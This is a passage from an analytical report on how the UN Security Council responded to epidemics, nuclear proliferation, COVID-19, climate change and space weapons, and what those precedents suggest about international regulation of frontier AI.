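The practical results were modest. Ban told the Council that by 2011 HIV training before deployment had become standard, the UN had trained more than 1,500 peacekeepers as peer counsellors, and some 14,000 were receiving testing or counselling. These figures do not show how many infections the programme prevented. Michel Sidibé, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, called progress among people in uniform uneven and insufficient, and said the risk HIV posed to peace was "far more nuanced than we thought in 2000".

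Like HIV, frontier AI has no single host state, and the Council could respond in a similar way, by setting rules for the AI systems that UN missions use. Such rules would be useful and probably uncontroversial, but they would not apply to the companies that train the models.

### Whether a disease can be a threat to the peace

Lawyers disagree about whether the Council stretched Article 39 of the Charter in resolution 2177, and about whether that matters, given how little the Council then ordered.

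There is a strong case that the Council stayed within its powers. Wilson, in *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak*, notes that Article 39 does not require an armed attack, a military threat or even a dispute between states. Whether to find a threat to the peace is essentially a political choice, and a finding would exceed the Council's powers only in extreme cases. Since the Cold War the Council has found such threats in human rights abuses, the overthrow of elected governments and terrorism. Wilson places Ebola in a broader move towards "human security", the idea that security means protecting people from dangers such as hunger and disease as well as states from invasion.

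On the day of the vote, Phelan, Gostin and Lucey (2014) made a more practical case in *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat*. They argued that the outbreak had already crossed several borders and endangered food, housing, travel and trade across a whole region.

Ilja Richard Pavone, an Italian researcher in international law, thought the Council had stretched the concept of a threat to peace in a highly innovative way. In *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2016), he argued that it had for the first time treated a wholly natural event as dangerous to peace. He wrote that the discussion would have been quite different if someone had released the virus deliberately. But he also considered the resolution less revolutionary than many scholars supposed, because the Council only recommended measures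 and took no binding decision.

Robert Frau's *Law as an Antidote?* (2016) is more critical, treating resolution 2177 as a Chapter VII resolution that produced no effective legal remedy. In his view, international law gives several actors the means to fight an outbreak, but the Security Council is not one of them.

Burci and Quirin take a position between these. They note that the wording of the finding points to Chapter VII, but that the finding appears only in the preamble and that enforcement in such a case "cannot be directed against particular 'targets'". This last point seems too strong, because the governments that had closed their borders could have obeyed an order. The Council chose to appeal to them in 2014, but it might have made that appeal binding. In 2004, a panel convened by the Secretary-General had envisaged something similar, with the Council working with WHO to enforce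 quarantine measures under Chapter VII.

Wilson is more persuasive on the narrow legal question, since the Charter leaves "threat to the peace" undefined and no state on the Council objected. If a naturally occurring virus can threaten the peace, it is hard to see why an AI system that escapes its developer's control could not, even if nobody meant any harm. Frau's complaint is harder to answer, because Resolution 2177 is a precedent for naming a new kind of threat but not for compelling anyone to deal with it. Pavone later defended the resolution's practical value in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, published by the European Society of International Law. He accepted that the Council's role had been symbolic, since it imposed no sanctions and authorised no force, but thought it crucial for funding and coordination.

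### Why no permanent member objected

In 2014 Ebola patients were in identifiable places in three small countries, and the UN already had peacekeepers in Liberia and aid workers in Guinea and Sierra Leone. According to the Crisis Group, this made the Council's options fairly clear. All three governments wanted foreigners to come in, so the Council did not have to decide what to do about a host state that refused.

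Nobody accused a great power of anything either. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council that "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries", and no speaker suggested that another country had caused it. Argentina blamed severe global inequality, a criticism not directed at any one state. An AI incident would be different, because investigators can usually name the company that built the model and the state that licenses it.

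All five permanent members could present themselves as donors. The United States announced 3,000 troops, and Britain promised 700 treatment beds for Sierra Leone. France was setting up a military hospital in Guinea, where Russia had already sent a team of epidemic specialists. China told the General Assembly that it had 174 medical experts in the worst-hit countries and had pledged a further 200 million yuan (United Nations, *Gravely Concerned over Ebola Outbreak in West Africa, General Assembly Adopts Resolution*, 2014).

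The United States and China cooperated unusually well against Ebola, even though the Council was bitterly divided over Syria and Ukraine that year. In 2020, by contrast, their quarrel delayed a resolution on COVID-19 for months. Neither country gave up anything by voting for action on Ebola, so that vote is weaker evidence of how they would vote on a problem that one of them had caused, or on limits to an industry in which they compete.

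The HIV debate did come close to a commercial interest of some permanent members. Namibia, Tunisia and Malaysia all brought up the price of AIDS drugs, and companies in the United States and Western Europe held most of the patents. In resolution 1308, adopted in 2000, the Council only expressed "keen interest in additional discussion" of the subject among UN bodies, states and industry. It is unclear whether a permanent member insisted on that wording, and the Council may simply have thought drug prices were outside its remit. In 2014, by contrast, it called directly on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the Ebola-hit countries.

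## Nonproliferation: compelling states that had no veto

The West African governments asked the Security Council to act against Ebola, but Iraq, North Korea and Iran opposed its efforts to keep nuclear weapons from them. The Council ordered the three countries to give up programmes they valued and restricted their trade to make them comply. None of them had a veto, so they could not block the resolutions. The five permanent members could, but all of them voted for the main sanctions resolutions.

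### The five recognised nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty commits its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

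The five nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, partly by coincidence. In 1945, when the Charter gave them their seats, only the United States was close to having a bomb. In 1968 the government in Taipei still held China's seat, but Beijing had tested a weapon. France and China joined the NPT only in 1992.

The Council has never imposed any measure on the nuclear arsenals of its five permanent members. In resolution 1887 of 2009, it only called on NPT members to pursue the disarmament talks they had already promised. In those five states, the IAEA inspects only the nuclear sites that their governments choose to offer. The United States and China would be in the same position on frontier AI.

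### Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The same day, the Council determined in resolution 660 that the invasion had breached international peace and security. It imposed a near-total trade embargo four days later and authorised force in November. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991.

On 3 April 1991 the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687, under Chapter VII. Iraq had to accept "unconditionally" the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and give up any material usable in nuclear weapons. The embargo would stay until it complied. The Council's finding under Article 39 rested on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, though the Council also mentioned in the preamble the threat such weapons posed to the region. Iraq accepted three days later, complaining that it had no choice.

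The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice, but Iraqi officials obstructed them from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors chased trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found documents on the nuclear weapons programme. Until 1995 Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme.

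The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. They returned in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC, while American and British troops gathered nearby. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 after failing to win support for a resolution authorising the invasion. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

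In the 1980s Iraq evaded nuclear inspection because the IAEA visited only the sites that Iraq declared. After 1991, inspectors with wider powers found and destroyed a great deal, but they could not prove that nothing was left, even though the government had been defeated and they searched for years. The embargo that backed the inspectors severely harmed Iraqi civilians, and from 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine.

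### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The next month, the IAEA's board reported the country to the Council, a step called a referral. The Council did little more than voice concern until North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, determining that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security". It ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons completely, verifiably and irreversibly. It banned trade in heavy weapons and in goods useful for nuclear or missile work, banned luxury exports to the country, and froze the assets of people and companies linked to the programmes. The Council cited Article 41, which covers measures short of force, and this reassured China and Russia that the text did not authorise an attack.

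The Council adopted nine more sanctions resolutions by the end of 2017, all unanimously. By then it had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home. From 2009 a panel of experts tracked violations for the Council.

North Korea let inspectors in only when it suited the government. It expelled IAEA staff in December 2002, readmitted them in 2007 under a deal with five other countries, then expelled them again in April 2009 and has not let them back since. The panel of experts therefore worked from outside the country, using shipping records, satellite images and reports from governments.

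The sanctions made North Korea's nuclear programme more expensive but did not stop it. The country carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Unlike Iraq, it had not lost a war, and it shares a border with China, its main trading partner. The sanctions' effect has always depended heavily on how strictly China applies them.

### Iran

Iran is a member of the NPT and says its nuclear programme is peaceful. In 2002 an exile group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not declared. The IAEA's board voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Council, with all five permanent members in favour.

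In resolution 1696 of July 2006, the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed sanctions in resolution 1737. The sanctions banned the supply of goods for enrichment, heavy-water work and missiles, and froze the assets of people and companies involved. The Council added to these measures in 2007 and 2008. In resolution 1929 of 2010, it barred sales of heavy weapons to Iran, prohibited work on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and created a panel of experts.

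The Council did not explicitly state in resolution 1737 that Iran threatened the peace. It expressed concern at "the proliferation risks" of Iran's nuclear programme and then cited Article 41, from which lawyers generally infer that it had determined there was a threat. Permanent members that dislike the label can therefore leave it out and still vote for the measures, which might matter in a negotiation over AI.

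Throughout these years the IAEA could visit Iran's declared sites, but in 2006 Iran stopped applying an additional agreement that gave inspectors access to undeclared places at short notice. Nine years of sanctions and talks led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in 2015, in which Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and closer inspection in exchange for an end to the UN sanctions. This was the only one of the three cases to end in a settlement that the target had negotiated, though the settlement did not last.

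Some elected members opposed the sanctions on Iraq and Iran, but they had too few votes to stop them.

| Resolution | Target | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 687 (1991) | Iraq | 12 | Cuba | Ecuador, Yemen |
| 1718 (2006) | North Korea | 15 | None | None |
| 1696 (2006) | Iran | 14 | Qatar | None |
| 1737 (2006) | Iran | 15 | None | None |
| 1803 (2008) | Iran | 14 | None | Indonesia |
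| 1929 (2010) | Iran | 12 | Brazil, Turkey | Lebanon |

### India and Pakistan

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172, which condemned the tests, demanded that both countries carry out no more, and called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and join the NPT. The Council also recalled its earlier view that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens international peace.

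The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, impose sanctions or send inspectors, partly because neither India nor Pakistan had joined the NPT, so neither had broken it. Iraq and Iran, by contrast, had violated their inspection agreements under the treaty. Some permanent members, including Russia and France, also did not want to punish India. The United States and Japan imposed their own sanctions, and Washington dropped most of its measures by late 2001.

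India and Pakistan both kept their weapons, though neither has tested one since 1998. In 2008 the group of countries that controls nuclear exports exempted India from its rules, allowing India to buy civilian reactors and fuel. A state without a veto thus became a target only if the permanent members also agreed that the case was worth a confrontation, and with India they did not.

### Resolution 1540: a duty on every state

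In February 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. His network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through private companies in several countries. No treaty dealt properly with sellers of this kind. The NPT binds governments, and its members had mostly left each government to police its own firms.

In September 2003 the United States had already proposed a resolution to close this gap. It worked on the text for months with the other permanent members before showing it to the elected members. At China's request, the drafters removed a reference to interdicting shipments. Some fifty states spoke in an open debate before the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII on 28 April 2004. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for it after seeking assurances that the Council would not apply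 it to past conduct.

Resolution 1540 applies to all states rather than targeting one. The Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery is a threat to international peace and security, and it imposed three obligations. States must not support non-state actors who try to obtain such weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use them. They must also control the relevant materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports. The Council defined a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

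That definition does not cover government arsenals, and the Council added that nothing in the resolution alters any party's rights under the NPT. The duties also bind the permanent members, but they already had laws of this kind and gave up nothing they wanted to keep. Several governments complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature.

A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors the resolution with the help of a small group of experts. States report on the laws they have passed, and the experts enter this information in a standard grid that shows the gaps. The committee also passes on requests for help with drafting laws or training customs officers. It has no inspectors and does not impose penalties. More than 180 states have sent at least one report, but governments write their own reports and the quality varies widely. The Council has renewed the committee several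 times, most recently until November 2032.

Resolution 1540 is the nonproliferation measure most relevant to AI, because the Council used it to require every government to regulate private parties in its territory. A similar resolution could oblige states to criminalise the theft of model weights or their sale to terrorists. The United States and China might well accept such a resolution, but it would do little about a company that lawfully trains a dangerous model with its government's approval.

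### Vetoes for North Korea

No permanent member vetoed a resolution on North Korea's weapons from 2006 until 26 May 2022. North Korea had launched 23 ballistic missiles since January of that year, six of them of intercontinental range by the American count. In resolution 2397 of 2017, the Council had decided to restrict oil supplies further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. The United States proposed a resolution that would have done so and tightened other sanctions. Thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022).

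China argued that sanctions would not solve the problem and blamed Washington for failing to respond when North Korea made concessions in 2018. Russia called tighter sanctions inhumane and said that the sanctions since 2006 had not brought security to the region. Both wanted a non-binding presidential statement instead. Japan's ambassador asked what the Council was for if it did not act in such a case.

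The humanitarian argument had some basis, since North Korea was in the middle of a COVID-19 outbreak. But China and Russia had both voted for the 2017 resolution, which promised further action, and North Korea had since done what the Council warned it against. By the time of the vote, though, relations among the permanent members had changed, and Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts on North Korea, while China abstained. The sanctions have no expiry date and stayed in force, but the panel's mandate expired at the end of April. Russia had a direct interest in the outcome. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon 2026), a newsletter article hostile to both governments, notes that the panel's last report documented several Russian violations of the sanctions in cooperation with North Korea. Eleven countries,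 including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. It can publish its findings, but it does not report on the Council's behalf.

### How snapback works

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had foreseen that a permanent member might one day protect Iran. The Western governments were willing to lift sanctions only if they could get them back, and an ordinary resolution to restore them would have been open to a Russian or Chinese veto. The solution was a clause in resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015 to endorse the deal. The clause, known as snapback, restores the old sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains the procedure, which has these steps:

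1. A participant in the deal that believes another has committed "significant non-performance" may take the complaint to a joint commission. The commission and its dispute procedure have up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If the dispute remains open, the participant may notify the Security Council. This starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
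4. The Council votes on the proposal, which needs nine votes and no veto.
5. If the Council has not adopted it by the end of the 30 days, the earlier sanctions resolutions apply again. No further vote takes place.

Under the clause, states that want to keep sanctions from returning must find nine votes and avoid a veto, so a single Western permanent member could bring the sanctions back. UN News (2025) lists the participants as China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Iran. Germany could therefore start the process without a seat on the Council.

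By voting for resolution 2231, Russia and China gave up their veto for ten years on one question about a third country, Iran. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, when the Council would also stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. Writers of an AI treaty might include a similar waiver, but they would be asking Washington and Beijing to give up their veto over measures against themselves.

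### The European powers use it

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran then breached its limits step by step. In August 2020 the first Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, but most Council members ignored the attempt, arguing that the United States was no longer a participant.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still participants in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent purity, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent and closer to the level of about 90 per cent used for weapons. In June the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

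On 28 August 2025 the three European governments notified the Council, citing Iran's stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times what the deal allowed. They also offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The date mattered because Russia would take over the Council's presidency in October and might have refused to put the required resolution to a vote.

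South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September 2025, submitted a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran. On 19 September, four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* gives each side's position. The text fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so no permanent member had to veto it. A week later, China and Russia proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for talks. That proposal failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025).

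The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). That was midnight GMT, so sources give the date as either 27 or 28 September. Earlier that month, Iran had agreed with the IAEA on how to resume inspections. The title of the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* indicates that Iran responded to the sanctions by suspending that agreement.

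### Russia and China reject the result

After the vote on 26 September, Russia's ambassador declared that "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China have held this position since, and they set out their case at a Council meeting on 9 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026, a machine-made transcript). Russia argued that the European letter was not a valid notification because the three governments had broken the deal themselves and had not gone through its dispute procedure first. In Russia's account, Resolution 2231 then expired on schedule, which ended the Council's business with Iran. A document circulated by the United Nations (2025) contains a similar argument that the dispute first had to be referred to the other participants.

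Britain replies that resolution 2231 requires only that a participant give notice of an issue it believes to be significant non-performance. This is the better reading, because the text leaves the judgement to the complaining state. Russia's strongest point concerns the dispute procedure, which the Europeans started in January 2020 and then suspended. It is debatable whether that was enough. But if a participant that breached the deal lost its right to complain, the clause would have been almost useless in any long quarrel in which each side accused the other.

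The UN Secretariat and the IAEA have treated the sanctions as restored. No body can settle the legal question with binding force for both camps, so each state in effect decides for itself. The trade that matters most to the sanctions is Iran's trade with Russia, China and a few other states in Asia and the Gulf, so Russia and China's refusal to recognise the sanctions undoes much of the clause's practical effect.

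They have also obstructed the committee that oversees the sanctions, which the Council set up in 2006 under resolution 1737. They could not use the veto to stop the Council from discussing it, because the agenda is a procedural matter. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) noted that Russia forced a vote on the agenda on 12 March 2026 and lost, with eleven members in favour of adopting it. Russia lost again on 9 June by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions. Disagreement over the 9 June briefing had already kept the Council from agreeing its programme of work for that month.

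They had more success where the Council works by consensus. Two members blocked the committee's quarterly report. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Secretary-General proposed members for a new panel of experts on Iran, but the Council never reached the consensus needed to appoint them. The dispute also spread to the sharing out of committee chairs. European members insisted on including the Iran committee, and Russia refused. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that in August the Council still had no agreed committee leaders for 2026, a record delay.

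Snapback had restored every rule in the old resolutions, including the panel's limited term. That term was about to expire when the IAEA's board voted on 9 September to refer Iran to the Council again (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The United States proposed extending the panel for a year, and Russia and China vetoed the proposal on 17 September. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes the Russian delegation as saying that the Council had "concluded its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue". The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, accused the two countries of trying to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran.

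The committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* pointed out, so the Council's majority considers it still in existence. After the veto, the United States said it would work on finding the committee a chair and updating the list of sanctioned people and companies. Russia and China would have to agree to both steps if the committee keeps to its usual practice of consensus.

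In late 2026, the UN and most of the Council therefore consider the sanctions legally in force, while Russia, China and Iran consider them void. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, and by September the fighting had reached a stalemate. The IAEA has been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms at up to 60 per cent purity, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026). France is considering a monitoring group outside the UN like the one for North Korea, and *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 1 October 2026) reported that Washington was seeking a new body to monitor the sanctions.

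## What the Council did when a permanent member was involved in the threat

Iran relied on Russia and China to obstruct the Council on its behalf, but a permanent member can block a resolution by itself when it is accused of causing a danger or dislikes how other members describe one. Permanent members have done so over subjects including a court judgment, climate change and a war. The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel to frontier AI because the dispute was between the United States and China.

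### COVID-19: the negotiations from March to May 2020

COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. China held the Council's presidency that month, but Estonia, an elected member, made the first proposal, for a press statement, on 18 March. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19*, China and South Africa then questioned whether the pandemic was linked to international peace and security, and whether the Council's mandate covered matters such as the global economy.

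At about the same time, President Emmanuel Macron of France began talks among the five permanent members on a resolution calling for a worldwide ceasefire. The talks soon stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China by using the phrase "Wuhan virus". China wanted no criticism, direct or indirect, of how it had handled the first weeks of the outbreak. Estonia then set its own draft aside.

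On 23 March the Secretary-General, António Guterres, publicly asked all warring parties to stop fighting so that aid workers could reach people at risk from the disease. By early May, 16 armed groups had paused their operations, according to The Conversation's *Coronavirus*, and Saudi Arabia had declared a ceasefire in Yemen. Guterres could not order anyone to stop, and he hoped the Council would back his appeal.

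While the permanent members were deadlocked, Tunisia drafted a resolution with the other nine elected members. The elected members also disagreed, mainly over sanctions. South Africa wanted the Council to encourage states to lift economic measures that hampered the medical response, while European members warned that the United States would never accept this. On 8 April Tunisia put the draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. South Africa objected the next day. A member without a veto therefore caused part of the delay, although the elected members were partly arguing about what a permanent member would accept.

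France persuaded the United States and China to call the disease simply COVID-19. It also won over the United States and Russia, which both had forces fighting in the Middle East, by exempting operations against terrorist groups from the ceasefire. France and Tunisia merged their drafts and presented the combined draft on 23 April.

By then a new dispute had arisen over WHO. President Donald Trump had suspended American funding for the agency on 14 April, accusing it of mismanaging the pandemic and covering it up. China insisted that the resolution mention WHO, as the Council's resolutions on HIV and Ebola had. The United States offered to withdraw all its other proposed changes, including a passage on "transparency" aimed at China, but refused any reference to the agency. Russia and five elected members sided with China. Others cared more about the ceasefire and urged China to give way.

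On 7 May France and Tunisia circulated a compromise that referred only to the UN system's "specialized health agencies". They believed the United States would accept it, but on 8 May the United States objected and the planned vote did not take place. A diplomat on the Council told CNN, "We are back to square one". The State Department replied that it wanted a ceasefire and that China was using the resolution to spread "false narratives" about the outbreak. It proposed either a resolution on the ceasefire alone or a broader one that committed states to transparency.

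The American refusal is a documented example of the pocket veto. It does not appear in any table of vetoes because no vote took place.

### Resolution 2532

Estonia and Germany suggested a shorter text that dealt only with the ceasefire, but few members were interested. The General Assembly had acknowledged WHO's crucial role in a resolution on COVID-19 adopted on 2 April. In June, France and Tunisia proposed that the Council write that it had "considered" that resolution. The United States agreed to this indirect reference, and then China did.

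Russia raised a late objection about sanctions. Guterres had suggested waiving sanctions that weakened countries' ability to respond to the pandemic, and the United States had asked the drafters to change the text from "welcoming" his proposals to "recognizing" them, which they did. Russia said it would submit amendments but did not. The members voted in writing, and on 1 July the Council announced that it had adopted resolution 2532 unanimously. By then, more than half a million people had died of COVID-19, according to the United Nations' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020).

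The Council demanded an immediate end to hostilities in all the conflicts on its agenda and called on the parties to observe a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It also asked the Secretary-General for regular updates and told peacekeeping missions to support host countries' efforts to contain the virus, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General’s Global Ceasefire Appeal* (2020). The Council did not mention WHO, the origin of the virus or transparency. It therefore placed no new duty on China to share information about the outbreak or on the United States to keep funding the international response.

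The resolution came too late to have much effect. Fighting had already resumed in Yemen and Colombia, and Guterres had to repeat his appeal in September. Lawyers disagree about the resolution's legal force. Pavone, writing for the European Society of International Law, reads it as a recommendation, while others read its demand for a ceasefire as a provisional measure under Article 40 of the UN Charter. An earlier vote would probably have given the first ceasefires more support, though nobody can show that they would have lasted.

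### Why the Council was slower than on Ebola

The Council's two main responses to epidemics differ in content as well as speed.

| | Ebola, resolution 2177 (2014) | COVID-19, resolution 2532 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from WHO's emergency declaration to the vote | About six weeks | Five months |
| Time from the main appeal to the vote | 20 days after three presidents wrote to the Secretary-General | 100 days after the Secretary-General called for a ceasefire |
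| Known deaths at the time of the vote | More than 2,500 | More than 500,000 |
| How the Council described the danger | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" |
| Reference to WHO | Named, with a request that states follow its recommendations | Not named |
| Members that led the work | The United States, in cooperation with China | France and Tunisia |

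The phrase about endangering peace comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Council used milder words for COVID-19 than for Ebola, although COVID-19 had killed about 200 times as many people. How the two responses compare in speed depends on the starting point. WHO received notice of the Ebola outbreak in March 2014 and learned of the first COVID-19 cases at the end of December 2019, so the Council took about six months from the first warning in both cases.

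Several explanations for the difference have nothing to do with the veto. One is scale, since Ebola was concentrated in West Africa, while COVID-19 had reached 114 countries by the time WHO called it a pandemic, and every Council member was dealing with an emergency at home. The Council also had peacekeepers in Liberia but none in China or Italy, which were among the first countries hit by COVID-19, and nobody would have expected it to send them. This helps explain why resolution 2532 is mostly about wars, where the Council already had missions and mandates. Diplomats were also negotiating by video link.

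American policy had also changed. The Obama administration had led the Council's work on Ebola in 2014. The Trump administration was leaving several international bodies and announced its departure from WHO during the negotiations. President Joe Biden reversed course, cancelling the withdrawal on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. Five days later, American diplomats stressed WHO's central role at a Council meeting on the pandemic, according to Security Council Report's *COVID-19* (2021). On 26 February the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2565, on access to vaccines in conflict zones. The United States and China had the same veto power throughout, so the veto alone cannot explain why the Council acted quickly on one occasion and slowly on another.

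These explanations account for much of the delay in March and April and for the modest content of the resolution, but not for the 54 days between the American objection of 8 May and the announcement on 1 July. By 8 May the members had settled most of the text and were stuck on how to refer to one UN agency. Without the veto, France and Tunisia could have put their draft to a vote in May and would probably have won despite American opposition.

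Pavone thinks a permanent member can veto only decisions, not recommendations, so the United States had no power to stop the resolution. But in practice, permanent members have vetoed several drafts that imposed no obligation, including one on climate change the following year.

### Climate change

On 13 December 2021 the Council voted on a draft by Ireland and Niger about the effects of climate change on security. China, the United States and Russia are among the world's largest emitters of greenhouse gases, but the sponsors proposed no limits on emissions. They asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years and wanted peacekeeping staff to have suitable training "within existing resources" (United Nations, 2021). Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) called the draft "a relatively modest text".

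The draft had 113 co-sponsors. Twelve members voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained, so Russia's vote was a veto.

The opponents, China, India and Russia, had already explained their position in nearly identical letters to the other members in late November, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). They argued that science did not support equating climate change with security concerns, that the subject belonged to the UN's climate convention, in which all countries take part, and that a small Council should not impose its view on the rest. Russia's deputy ambassador also warned that it "might be very dangerous" to open the way to Chapter VII measures.

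The draft does not mention Chapter VII, although according to the UN's press account of the meeting, the Council was acting under it. Russia was concerned about what the Council might do later, once it had accepted that climate change was a security matter. India also complained that rich countries were using the Council to avoid keeping their promises of climate finance. A proposal on frontier AI could meet similar objections, even if it required only a report.

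Russia proposed an alternative statement about the Sahel region of Africa, and China also said that the Council should keep dealing with climate risks country by country. That approach suits countries with conflicts already on the Council's agenda. For frontier AI, it would mean dealing with the United States and China.

In 2020 the United States, China and Russia resisted an earlier German draft so strongly that Germany never put it to a vote. A year later the United States, under Biden, voted in favour of the new draft. Kenya also voted in favour but declined to co-sponsor it, citing the risks of passing such a text without broad agreement.

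Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. Part of the reason may be that France and Tunisia had removed the words in the COVID-19 draft that the United States and China disagreed on. Ireland and Niger dropped a proposal for a special representative on climate risks from the climate draft, but Russia objected to having any such resolution, so no change of wording would have met its objection.

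### Nuclear weapons in outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and Russia are both parties. In February 2024 the American government disclosed an intelligence finding that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the treaty. A nuclear explosion in orbit would endanger more than 9,500 satellites (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*).

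The United States and Japan proposed a resolution affirming that parties must comply with the treaty and emphasising the need for further measures against an arms race in space. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race* reports that on 24 April thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The veto blocked a restatement of a rule that Russia had accepted more than fifty years earlier.

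Russia's ambassador said that the draft did too little and that its sponsors were hiding their lack of interest in keeping space free of all weapons. Before the vote, Russia and China had proposed an amendment to cover every kind of weapon. Seven members voted for it and seven against, leaving it short of the nine votes it needed. Russia's own draft failed by the same margin in May. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the seven that voted against it, according to UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*.

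President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that Russia would not have vetoed the resolution if it had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in space. The veto is suggestive but not proof, since Russia may have refused to endorse a resolution that its rival had designed as an accusation. Russia's own explanation is weaker, because the American and Japanese text would not have prevented a wider ban later. The American ambassador pointed out that the veto did not change Russia's duties under the treaty.

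### Cyber operations

Hostile cyber operations resemble frontier AI more than climate change or orbital weapons do. Private companies own most of the infrastructure, attackers can work from anywhere, and the permanent members accuse one another of carrying them out. The Council has discussed the subject since 2016 but has never adopted a text devoted to it, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026).

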